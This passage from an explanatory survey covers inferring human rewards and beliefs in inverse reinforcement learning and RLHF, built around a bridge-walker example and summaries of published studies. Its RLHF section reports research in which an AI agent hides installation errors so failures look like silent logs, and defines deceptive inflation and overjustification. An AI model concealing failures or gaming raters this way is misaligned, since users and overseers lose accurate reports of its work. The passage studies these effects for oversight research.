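|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Unsure, p = 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Unsure | Nearly certain, p = 0.95 | 1.4 | 18.5 |
| Unsure | Certain, p = 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The shrinkage still occurs with noise, though it is mild at α = 1, where the inflation disappears. At that level, reading a notice loses so little reward that even a confident walker often reads one by mistake, so the learner can infer little from the reading. The unsure walker also takes the long route on 15 per cent of trips, which a confident walker would do only if little were at stake. At α = 4, the walker reads the notice on 94 per cent of trips and takes the long route on 0.5 per cent, so the reading dominates the inference.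 A learner that assumes complete certainty and allows no taste for notices attributes the reading to noise at either level and underestimates the stakes.

When choices are noisy, the learner still invents tastes, and they are larger. If it knows that g = 3 and assumes the certain walker knows about the closure, it infers that the walker has a taste of 6 for the bridge, because that value exactly reproduces all the walker's first choices. For the unsure walker, it has to invent two tastes, 3.6 for the bridge and 1.2 for the notice.

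If the gain from an open bridge, G, differs from the loss from a closed one, L, the learner can misjudge their relative size. If choices are again perfect, a walker who sets off without reading shows only that (1 − p)L is at most 0.5. A learner that assumes p = 0.6 concludes that the certain walker's L is at most 1.25 but sets no upper limit on G, so the walker appears to value the bridge but not to mind turning back. If the learner treats the unsure walker as 95 per cent sure that the bridge is open, L must be at least 10 while G need only be above about 0.5, so the walker appears to dread turning back. If it treats them as 95 per cent sure that the bridge is closed, the limits swap and they appear to long for the bridge.

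### What an assistant would do with each reward

These errors would matter to an assistant that knows the bridge is closed and tries to help. Telling the certain walker about the closure is worth 3 to them, because they end up with 5 instead of 2. Telling the unsure walker is worth 0.5, because it saves them reading the notice.

An assistant that thinks the certain walker enjoys the walk to the bridge will say nothing or plan more trips to closed bridges. One that thinks the walker's stakes are at most 1.25 will treat the detour as minor. That assistant will stay silent if interrupting the walker subtracts 2 points, even though the warning would leave the walker 1 point better off. An assistant that attributes the right belief to the walker and has the map will tell them the bridge is closed.

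An assistant that has inferred that the unsure walker likes notices will supply them for their own sake. If it puts the taste at 0.8, it will think each notice leaves the walker 0.3 points better off, but a route past six notices the walker has no use for will lose them 3 points. An assistant that has inferred stakes of 10 will be overprotective. On another trip, it might book a taxi that loses the walker 6 points to rule out a detour that would lose them only 3.

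### Theorems about wrong models of people

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer to how bad the inferred reward can get when the model of the demonstrator is only slightly wrong. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the actions it predicts and those the person takes, and the reward's error by the squared distance between its true and inferred parameters.

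The pessimistic answer applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any record. However small a model error we allow, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the assumed model by less than that and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the record. The learner's squared error in inferring this demonstrator's reward is more than half the maximum that the range of parameters permits.

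The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the recorded actions. In Hong and colleagues' example, there is one recorded action, and a parameter θ between 0 and 1 sets the reward. The demonstrator behaves as the learner assumes, except that when θ is below 0.001, actions in a tiny window around the recorded one become a billion times as likely relative to the others. If the window is narrow enough, the overall change in behaviour is negligible, but the recorded action is now strong evidence that θ is below 0.001, which the learner has no reason to suspect. Hong and colleagues consider people who behave this way unlikely.

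The optimistic answer requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising a reward parameter starts to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the average model error, where c measures how sharply the person's choices depend on the reward. A better model therefore lowers this bound. If the person's choices barely change with the reward, c is small and the bound is loose.

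For a demonstrator with false internal dynamics, Hong and colleagues also bound the model error itself:

average model error ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and Δ is the largest total difference between the probabilities the demonstrator believes and those the learner assumes. With three actions, rewards of up to 10 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier on Δ is 6,000, so the guarantee is useful only when Δ is tiny. The certain walker's belief about the bridge is as wrong as possible, so Δ takes its maximum value of 2.

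Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring reward error by the distance between parameters. Stakes of 3 and 30 are far apart but rank the routes in the same order, while stakes of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but rank them in opposite orders. They instead use a distance that removes differences between rewards that can't affect how policies rank, then rescales both rewards to the same size. It runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. It also distinguishes small errors in the reward from large ones, which the analysis in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* could not do.

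They prove that if the learner's assumed dynamics differ at all from those the demonstrator plans with, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one, a distance they call very large. This holds whether the demonstrator plans perfectly, chooses by softmax, or follows nearly any other sensible model of choice. They prove the same for a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor.

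The bridge without a notice shows why. Suppose the walker has p = 0.60 and the learner assumes 0.61. Adding 39 to the reward for finding the bridge open and subtracting 61 from the reward for finding it closed leaves the bridge's expected value unchanged under the learner's assumption, since 0.61 × 39 = 0.39 × 61. No record of choices can therefore lead the learner to prefer the original reward to the altered one. For the real walker, however, the altered reward lowers the bridge's value from 5.6 to 4.6, below the long route's 5. Larger changes in the same proportion would lower it further.

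Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed behaviour, which any finite record contains. With α = 1, someone who knows the bridge is open and has stakes of 0.01 takes it on 50.25 per cent of trips, and someone with stakes of −0.01 takes it on 49.75 per cent. Their preferences are opposite, but it would take a huge number of trips to tell them apart. The theorem makes this case sound more alarming than it is, because the distance ignores the size of the stakes and neither walker would lose much by taking the wrong route.

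These theorems are compatible with the optimistic one because they rest on different assumptions. Skalse and Abate allow the reward to take almost any form, including the bizarre 39 and −61. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of parameters fits the record best. If a map fixes how much the walker dislikes each minute of walking, the bizarre reward is ruled out and a small error about p does limited harm. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might help, but warn that the true reward must be among those that remain. For example, if the walker likes riverbanks but the learner considers only rewards that ignore them, it can't infer that preference.

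### Experiments with wrong models

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more reassuring than the worst cases. In three small grid mazes, a simulated demonstrator could walk to a goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer place worth 1. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction, which could land the demonstrator in lava. The demonstrator underestimated that chance, so it headed for the goal even when the nearer place was the safer choice. It held this false belief confidently, but the learner assumed it knew the true odds.

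Small model errors led to small reward errors, and the error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally with the model error. The results were similar for a simulated demonstrator who planned too little for the future, and in a version of Lunar Lander where the unknown reward was the location of the landing pad.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. As they mixed more of that behaviour into the learner's model, the inferred location became steadily more accurate. The model was bound to improve smoothly this way, but it might not if a researcher replaced one theory of what players believe with another. The learner also had only one unknown location to infer,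 which left little room for it to attribute preferences to the players that they didn't have.

Other experiments show that a wrong assumption can do considerable damage. Reddy and colleagues' gridworld learner failed to learn the reward at all when it assumed that a confused user knew the real controls. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared learners that knew a simulated person's bias with learners that always assumed softmax choice. In random decision problems and a driving task, wrongly assuming softmax choice did far more harm than the differences between biases.

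One of their examples resembles the walker who cares too little about the detour. A person who plans only a few steps ahead misses a large reward beyond that range and goes to a smaller one nearby. A learner that assumes the person considered both rewards infers that the smaller one is worth nearly as much as the larger.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where raters may see only a log, a video or a final answer when they compare a program's behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early simulation in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

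*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what standard RLHF learns from such ratings. In its model, the rater sees observations, forms a belief about what happened, and makes a softmax choice based on the return (total reward) expected under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, as in the top row of the first table, and in the same way it infers preferences that the rater doesn't have.

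In one example, an AI agent tries to install software for a user who sees only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same silent log as no attempt. Compared with no attempt, a visible failure is worth −5 to the user and a hidden one is worth −(5 + r), where r is how much they mind the concealment. If the user gives probability q to a hidden failure when they see a silent log, they value that log at −q(5 + r). They therefore prefer it to an error message whenever q is below 5/(5 + r).

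With r = 1, the limit is about 0.83, so a user who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure still prefers the silent log. Knowing that a failure may be hidden is not enough to protect them. With q = 0.5, standard RLHF assigns a hidden failure a value of −3, when its true value to the user is −6, so the learned reward favours concealment even though the user doesn't.

Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy trained this way is worse than the best policy, it shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy gets higher ratings than the best policy, and raters overestimate it more than they do the best policy. In overjustification, the policy gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating it, as when an agent fills the log with details the user would prefer not to read.

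### Are the raters aware of what they cannot see?

In Lang and colleagues' model, raters may know they are missing something and spread their belief over several possibilities, or they may be confidently wrong. Their ratings don't show which, because a rater who is certain that a hidden outcome is worth 5 makes the same choices as one who thinks it equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. Unlike the walkers, who have a notice to read, raters can't open the full log or ask the system a question, so they never show doubt by looking for information.

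The difference between an uncertain demonstrator and a confidently mistaken one affects the inferred reward only through the average, provided the learner gets that average right. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal Bayesian rater who knew which policy they were rating would give feedback that was correct on average, even without seeing what happened. Problems arise when the rater's beliefs don't match what the policy does.

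If the learner knows the raters' beliefs, it can account for them, and Lang and colleagues characterise what it can then infer. The ratings may still not distinguish between some rewards. In the software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors. The ratings therefore determine only a weighted average of the two outcomes' values, and the learner can raise one value and lower the other to compensate without changing the fit.

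Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four settings, two based on the software example and two based on a similar one in which the agent could fill the log with unwanted detail. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. A learner given the raters' exact beliefs chose the right one in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors because of the invisible differences. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, since their theory predicted that the ratings would not be enough to identify the right policy there either.

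A real learner would know the raters' beliefs only approximately. Lang and colleagues show that if no invisible differences remain, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs leads to a proportionally small error in the inferred return. The constant of proportionality can be large when the ratings only just distinguish between rewards. This result is much more favorable than Skalse and Abate's, but its condition that no invisible differences remain excludes the kind of altered reward that causes the problem they found.

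Errors about belief can also accumulate when events unfold over many steps. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a program that fits a POMDP to data, uses it to compute beliefs along each recorded trajectory, and infers a reward from people's comparisons. Their limit on the reward error has three parts. The first shrinks as people supply more comparisons. The second comes from errors in the fitted POMDP, and more comparisons don't remove it. The third comes from a technical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable.

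Whether the belief errors stay under control depends on how quickly the world forgets its past. Let u be the smallest overlap between the next states that two different current states can lead to, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap, and let v be the same for observations. The guarantee requires

m = (1 − u)(4 − 3v) < 1

The expected error in the belief is then at most 1/(1 − m) times a limit on the error that one step adds. With u = 0.8 and v = 0.5, m is 0.5 and the multiplier is 2. But a bridge that is permanently open or closed has u = 0, so m is at least 1 and the guarantee doesn't apply. Zolnouri and Cayci also assume that the starting belief gives every state a nonzero probability, which rules out the certain walker.

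### Features that raters fail to notice

Lang and Forré represent a rater's belief as a list of numbers, one for how strongly each relevant feature seems to be present, because people don't form probabilities over everything a program might have done. In their main example, the features of a piece of code are a security vulnerability, a syntax error, simplicity and validity. One block of code is valid but contains a vulnerability that the rater misses. If the rater never notices a vulnerability in any block, the feedback doesn't show how much they mind vulnerabilities, and a reward that favours vulnerabilities fits the feedback perfectly.

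Adding a block in which the rater notices the vulnerability solves the problem, provided the learner is told which vulnerability the rater missed. Suppose the rater adds 5 for valid code and subtracts 10 for a vulnerability. The block with the noticed vulnerability scores −5 and the block with the missed one scores 5. A learner that accounts for the miss recovers the −10, but a learner that assumes the rater saw both vulnerabilities has two apparently identical blocks with different scores. If the other blocks have fixed the value of validity at 5, its best least-squares fit gives both blocks 0, which makes a vulnerability worth −5, half the true penalty.

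This representation can't separate doubt from degree. A rater who is certain that a task is half done can have the same number for "finished" as one who thinks the task is equally likely to be finished or not started.

Nobody has a full list of what raters notice, so a learner may need a substitute for the true model of their beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute works if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can, and if the feedback leaves no invisible differences under it. They suggest building one from a capable AI model, using its internal representations in place of the rater's features. To reproduce the rater's blind spots, they suggest prompting the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They describe this part of the proposal as speculative and haven't tested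 it. A model can imitate what a person would say while its internal representations still encode the vulnerability that the person missed.

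## Deciding between the two models

A researcher can't choose between the two models of belief from the demonstrator's behaviour alone, because behaviour supplies far fewer numbers than are needed to specify both the reward and the belief.

### Counting what behaviour reveals

Rawat and Rust count the known and unknown quantities. Suppose a task has |S| states with |A| actions in each, and we have watched the demonstrator long enough to know exactly how often they take each action in each state. The frequencies in each state add up to 1, so we have |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. The discount factor is one unknown, the reward adds |S|(|A| − 1), and the dynamics that the demonstrator believes in add |S|²|A|, one probability for each combination of state, action and next state. With ten states and three actions, we would have to determine 321 unknowns from 20 known numbers. If we leave out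 the probabilities that follow from the others, 291 unknowns remain.

The simplest case is the bridge without a notice. Under softmax choice, the log odds of taking the bridge over the long route are αg(2p − 1), so their value alone can't determine α, the stakes g, and the walker's probability p that the bridge is open. If α = 1, log odds of 0.6 fit a walker with g = 3 and p = 0.6, one with g = 1 and p = 0.8, and one with g = 0.6 who is certain that the bridge is open.

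Economists assume rational expectations because it removes most of the unknowns. If the demonstrator's beliefs match the real dynamics, a researcher can estimate those dynamics from recorded transitions, which eliminates 300 of the 321 unknowns. Researchers often assume the discount factor too. That leaves 20 unknown rewards and 20 known numbers, provided that the reward for one "anchor" action in each state is already known. In a study of serialised-fiction readers that Rawat and Rust describe, the anchor is giving up on the serial, which is assumed to be worth zero from then on. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor produces wrong rewards in a model that still fits the behaviour perfectly.

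A good fit can't justify the assumption about beliefs either. Rawat and Rust point out that, with α = 1, setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it always reproduces the behaviour exactly. Under that reward, the smoothed value of every state is the logarithm of 1, which is zero, so it makes no difference where the demonstrator thinks an action leads. The same reward therefore fits perfectly whether we assume that the demonstrator is well informed, uncertain or confidently mistaken.

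Researchers have to add some restriction from outside the record, but they can choose which one. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) divide the description of a demonstrator into a part that the researcher fixes and a part that the program learns. One such division assumes perfect knowledge and learns only the reward, but they consider this too restrictive for understanding how people behave. Several of the earlier methods they compare learn a demonstrator's mistaken beliefs about the dynamics, but none represents a demonstrator's uncertainty about their own knowledge of the environment, while their own example includes both.

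### Comparing the models on an ordinary record

Comparing the two models is straightforward once we fix the reward and the noise. Suppose g = 3, the notice subtracts 0.5 from the reward, and α = 2. The table gives the probability of each first choice for the two original walkers.

| First choice | Unsure walker, p = 0.6 | Certain walker, p = 1 | What one such choice favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the notice | 0.76 | 0.27 | Uncertainty, by 2.8 to 1 |
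| Sets off over the bridge | 0.19 | 0.73 | Certainty, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Takes the long route | 0.056 | 0.002 | Uncertainty, by 31 to 1 |

If a walker comes to three unfamiliar bridges with the same belief about each and reads all three notices, the odds multiply to about 22 to 1 in favour of uncertainty. The odds would not multiply this way for three readings at a single bridge, because the first reading would change the walker's belief. For either kind of walker, the odds in favour of the correct model reach 100 to 1 after six or seven independent trips on average.

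The researcher still has to combine these odds with their prior beliefs. Someone who expected nine in ten walkers to be certain should put the probability that this one is unsure at 24 per cent after one reading and 71 per cent after three.

The odds also depend on the stakes and, heavily, on the assumed noise. Three readings favour uncertainty by only 3.7 to 1 if α = 1, but by about 490 to 1 if α = 4. With α = 2 and stakes of 1, a single reading favours uncertainty by 1.3 to 1. Higher stakes can't raise that above 3.7 to 1, because the certain walker still reads 27 per cent of notices by mistake.

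The most fragile assumption is that nobody enjoys reading notices. A walker who is certain but gets 1 point of pleasure from reading will read 73 per cent of the time, almost as often as the unsure walker. If half of all walkers, certain or not, enjoy reading this much, three readings favour uncertainty by about 3 to 1 instead of 22 to 1.

### Inferring belief and reward jointly

Evans and colleagues infer the reward from the demonstrator's actions instead of fixing it in advance. They describe each possible demonstrator by a utility for every outcome, a prior belief, a noise level, and whether and how strongly the demonstrator gives in to temptations that are close at hand. Their program starts with uniform probabilities over a bounded range for each of these, then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of every combination given the observed actions. The resulting joint posterior shows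 which beliefs go with which preferences.

In one example, a person looking for lunch takes an unnecessarily long route to a vegetarian café, passing a noodle shop that turns out to be closed. They may have been avoiding a tempting doughnut shop, may have chosen the route badly, or may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. In the joint posterior, if the person strongly believed the noodle shop was open, the path is most plausible when they also like noodles a lot. If they didn't believe it was open, the path is equally plausible however much they like noodles. A program that reported separate best guesses for the belief and the preference would lose this connection, so readers couldn't use new information about one to help infer the other.

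Evans and colleagues then tested whether people explain such paths as the model does. In their second experiment, 31 participants saw a person end up at the further of two doughnut shops, and 40 saw the path past the noodle shop. Participants knew nothing about the person's tastes or knowledge and wrote their own explanations, which the researchers sorted into categories and compared with the model's. For both paths, people and the model had the same top three explanations, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation.

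The experiment supports separating false beliefs from preferences, but it didn't try to separate false beliefs from acknowledged uncertainty. The researchers counted the person as not knowing that the nearer doughnut shop was open if the person gave that a probability below 0.15, and as falsely believing that the noodle shop was open if the person gave that a probability above 0.85. Both are confident errors. A person who gave each shop an even chance of being open would fit neither category.

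Like the food-truck experiments, it used human judgement as the standard of correctness. Evans and colleagues call finding a better standard a priority for later work.

### Changing prices and payoffs

Two models that fit the same record may predict different behaviour in a situation that nobody has tried. Doubling the stakes to 6 would raise the unsure walker's rate of reading from 76 to 98 per cent, while the certain walker who enjoys notices would stay at 73 per cent. Economists have tested models this way. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), whose model, estimated from the control group of a field experiment, accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change.

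An experimenter can also use changes in price to measure the belief and the stakes. First, they vary the price of the notice until the walker reads it as often as they set off without reading. By the price formula, this happens at g(1 − p). Next, they remove the notice and offer a payment for taking the long route, raising it until the walker takes each route equally often. This payment is g(2p − 1). Suppose the two amounts are 1.2 and 0.6:

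g(1 − p) = 1.2

g(2p − 1) = 0.6

Doubling the first equation and adding the second gives g = 3, and then p = 0.6. For the certain walker, the two amounts are 0 and 3, so the same equations give g = 3 and p = 1.

This method works without knowing how noisy the walker is, because under softmax choice the walker chooses two options equally often exactly when they are equally valuable, whatever α is. It also tolerates small errors. If each amount is off by up to 0.1, the estimate of p stays between 0.58 and 0.62, and the estimate of g between 2.7 and 3.3. When the walker is nearly certain, the amounts must be measured more precisely, because the prices that walkers with p = 0.99 and p = 1 would pay for the notice differ by only 0.03.

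The equations assume that the gain from an open bridge equals the loss from a closed one. If the gain G and the loss L can differ, the two amounts are (1 − p)L and pG − (1 − p)L, which leaves three unknowns and two equations. To get a third equation, the experimenter adds a bonus of 1 point for crossing when the bridge is open, then finds the payment for the long route again. That payment rises by exactly p.

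| Walker | Highest price for the notice | Payment needed to take the long route | Rise in that payment with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3, G = 6, L = 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| p = 0.6, G = 3, L = 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| p = 0.9, G = 2, L = 12 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| p = 1, G = 3, L = 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

All of this assumes a risk-neutral walker. Suppose instead that a walker with p = 0.8 judges the original payoffs by their logarithms, as the risk-averse walker did earlier. This walker would pay up to 1.19 for the notice and would need 1.06 to take the long route, so the two equations would give p = 0.65 and g = 3.4. The bonus gives p = 0.60, so it doesn't correct the error. In both cases the experimenter would mistake a dislike of risk for additional doubt. The experimenter can measure that dislike separately with a gamble whose odds are known. This walker would value a coin toss between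 8 and 2 at 4, whereas a risk-neutral walker would value it at 5.

### Tasks where the reward is known

In some tasks the researcher can be fairly sure what the demonstrator wants and has to infer only the demonstrator's beliefs. Rawat and Rust's example is *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2025) by Axel Anderson and others, including Rust. It assumes that a professional server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The state is the score and the action is the direction of the serve. With the reward fixed and some limits on the form of the beliefs, the researcher can infer from the choice of direction how the server thinks each kind of serve affects the chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues conclude that servers play suboptimally because their beliefs are distorted.

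The conclusion depends on the assumed reward being right. A server who was conserving energy, or saving a favourite serve for a later game, would appear to have false beliefs about which serves work.

Knowing the reward also doesn't show how sure the server is. Suppose one server is certain that a wide serve wins 60 per cent of the time, and another thinks that 50 and 70 per cent are equally likely. On a single point, both should choose the same direction, because both give the wide serve a 60 per cent chance of winning. Cautious and confident controllers can likewise make identical first moves. To tell the two servers apart, an observer still needs evidence of experimenting or revising.

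### Observing the same person under different rules

When the reward is unknown, a second environment can reveal more about it. Even a preference learner that knows the demonstrator's belief can't distinguish between certain rewards by watching one environment. Let h(s) be any number attached to each state. Rawat and Rust explain that the following reward leads to the same behaviour as R:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

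At the bridge, for example, the learner might infer a bonus of 4 for setting off and a penalty of 4 at the far end. For a walker who expects every crossing to succeed, the two cancel, so the learner can't detect them from the walker's choices. An assistant that adopted this reward and knew that the bridge was closed would count the bonus but not the penalty, because the walker would never reach the far end. It would value setting off at 6 and the long route at 5, so it would send the walker to the closed bridge.

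The walker takes the long route when they know the bridge is closed, so watching them in that situation exposes the mistake. Rawat and Rust report that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general result of this kind in 2021: observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward, up to a constant. They cite other work showing that watching experts with different planning horizons can determine the discount factor as well.

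The less precise the data, the more the two environments have to differ. Suppose the learner can infer the value of setting off from the walker's behaviour to within 0.1 in one environment and exactly in the other. If the bridge is always open in one and never in the other, the learner's estimate of the penalty at the far end is off by at most 0.1. If the bridge is always open in one and open on 95 per cent of days in the other, the estimate can be off by as much as 2.

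More importantly, a mistaken demonstrator has to believe that the dynamics differ between the two environments. If an experimenter closes the bridge and the certain walker doesn't find out, the walker's internal dynamics stay the same. The walker sets off just as before, so the second environment reveals nothing new about the reward.

### Supplying a fact or asking a question

An experimenter can change a walker's belief directly by giving them information. If both of the original walkers get a full and trusted report that the bridge is closed, they take the long route. This helps identify the reward but doesn't show which of them had doubts.

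A weak hint does separate the unsure walker from the certain one. Suppose there is no notice, and the experimenter passes on a report of a closure from a source that is right 85 per cent of the time. Like the unreliable notice, this lowers the unsure walker's p to 0.21 and leaves the certain walker's at 1. With g = 3 and α = 2, the unsure walker sets off over the bridge on 3 per cent of trips and the certain walker on 99.8 per cent. Setting off over the bridge therefore favours certainty by about 34 to 1, and taking the long route favours uncertainty by nearly 400 to 1. One trip after a hint can thus be stronger evidence than three readings of the notice.

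The experimenter can also use hints to measure p. Suppose gains and losses are equal, and a source that is right with probability h reports that the bridge is closed. A perfect planner will turn back if their p is between one half and h, and will continue to the bridge if it is higher. The experimenter can therefore find where p lies, without knowing g, by giving increasingly reliable hints to similar walkers or to one walker at similar bridges. This works only if the walker believes what the experimenter says about the source's reliability. A walker who distrusts the source will look more certain than they are.

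Asking "How likely is it that the bridge is open?" is simpler still, and the price measurements can be used to check the answer. Suppose the walker who would pay 1.2 for the notice and accept 0.6 for the long route answers 0.7. The first amount then implies stakes of 4 and the second implies stakes of 1.5, so either the answer or one of the other assumptions is wrong. If the walker had answered 0.6, both estimates of the stakes would have been 3.

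Asking after the choice is safer than asking before it, because a question about whether the bridge is open may create doubt in someone who had never considered that it might be closed.

### Testing whether someone pays for information sensibly

So far, the researcher could see whether the walker read the notice. Often nobody can see what someone looked at or how carefully. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents a test from economics for this situation as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and credits it to Caplin and Dean (2015). The test concerns a person who chooses how attentive to be, gives something up to be more attentive, and then takes the best action given what they noticed. The researcher observes only the true state and the action, over many trials, in at least two conditions with different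 rewards.

Suppose the bridge is open on half of all days, and the walker can study the river as closely as they like before choosing. The stakes are 1 in one condition and 3 in the other. The table shows the walker's behaviour and their average gain compared with always taking the long route. The last column shows what they would have gained if they had studied the river as closely as they did in the other condition.

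| Stakes | Crosses when open | Sets off when closed | Average gain | Gain with the other condition's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The test has two parts. The first, called "no improving action switches", requires each action to be the best one given how often each state holds when the person takes it. At the higher stakes, the bridge is open on 90 per cent of the days when the walker sets off for it, so setting off is the best action. The second part, "no improving attention cycles", requires that swapping attention between conditions would not raise the total gain. Here the total is 1.3, and swapping would reduce it to 0.7. The effort that attention takes doesn't affect this comparison, because the walker uses the same two amounts of attention either way.

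This walker passes the test, and the record also limits how large the penalty for looking closely could have been. It must have been at least 0.3 more than the penalty for a casual look, or the walker would have looked closely at the lower stakes too, and at most 0.9 more, or looking closely wouldn't have been worthwhile at the higher stakes. A walker who looked closely at stakes of 1 and casually at stakes of 3 would fail, since no fixed penalty for attention could explain that pattern. Krishnamurthy also extends the test to people who keep gathering evidence until they decide to stop, like the listener in the Tiger problem.

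Confident false beliefs are harder to detect this way, because the test assumes that the person's prior matches how often each state really occurs. The certain walker, for example, never looks and always sets off when the stakes are 3. If the bridge is open on one day in three, setting off is worth 4 on average and the long route is worth 5, so the walker fails the first part of the test. But failing doesn't show whether the walker has a false prior or just chooses badly. If the bridge is open on two days in three, setting off is worth 6 on average and the same walker passes. The test then can't distinguish this walker from one who knows the odds and has decided that looking isn't worth the effort.

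Passing this test isn't firm evidence of doubt either. Someone who can see without effort whether the bridge is open, and chooses by softmax with α = 1, crosses an open bridge 73 per cent of the time at stakes of 1 and 95 per cent at stakes of 3. They make fewer errors when more is at stake, which in this test looks the same as making the effort to look more closely.

The conclusions above all depend on knowing the rewards. Krishnamurthy warns that if the rewards and the effort attention takes are both unknown, arbitrary values of the two can pass the test. For example, a person who doesn't care about any outcome and learns without effort is consistent with any record of choices. He recommends requiring the inequalities to hold by some margin, which excludes that trivial explanation. With only one condition, the attention part of the test rules out nothing.

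### Looking inside a language-model agent

When the demonstrator is a program, researchers can look for its beliefs in its internal activity. Okcu, Wang and colleagues did this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026), studying gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, as it moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the model's position and the status of the key and door from its activations. They treated the probes' output as the model's belief, and used the model's moves to infer how much it valued each state.

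The expected loss from each move has two parts. The belief-action gap is what the walker loses by not taking the best action given their belief. The rest is the value of perfect information about the state. Without a notice, an unsure walker with p = 0.6 who takes the long route has a gap of 0.6, because the bridge looked better, and would gain a further 1.2 from knowing the truth. The value of perfect information is zero for a walker who is certain, so it is directly relevant to choosing between the two models of belief.

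Across 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.467 before the model reasoned about its move and 0.268 afterwards, while the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the model became less sure where it was but acted more sensibly on what it believed.

The model's apparent doubt could be due to a loss of accuracy in the probes. The probes identified its exact position in 34.8 per cent of new cases before it reasoned and 13.1 per cent afterwards. The prompt also showed the model the whole grid at every step, including its own position, so it had little to be unsure about. When Okcu and colleagues asked the model directly about its surroundings, its answers became slightly more certain around the point where it settled on a move. The researchers caution that a probe shows what information is available in the activations, not what the model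 believes or uses. The inferred values are also weak evidence, because they predicted only 45.2 per cent of new moves after reasoning, with four moves to choose from.

Okcu and colleagues also found a kind of error that neither model of belief covers. In three cases they examined, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. In 682 cases where the agent's preferred move changed while it was reasoning, the correctness of its answers about its surroundings changed in only 14. A preference learner that attributed every poor move to a false belief or to doubt would misinterpret this agent, even if it had accurate access to what the agent knew.

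In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) instead rely on behaviour in several environments. They gave language models 24 different personas and had them play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. From the choices, they inferred the weight each language model gave to its own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. They estimated short-sighted planning, repetition and random slips at the same time, so that these errors would not distort the preference estimates. Decision models fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others, but preferences measured with 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict what happened in the games.

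Abels and colleagues point out that an agent may cooperate because it cares about the other player or because it misjudges how the other player will behave. However, their method calculates the value of each action from an assumed model of the partner, so it doesn't estimate what the agent believes about that partner. Predicting across games offers some protection, since a misunderstanding of one game's rules shouldn't carry over to another. But an agent that wrongly expected every partner to return favours would take that belief into all three games, where the method could misclassify it as generosity.
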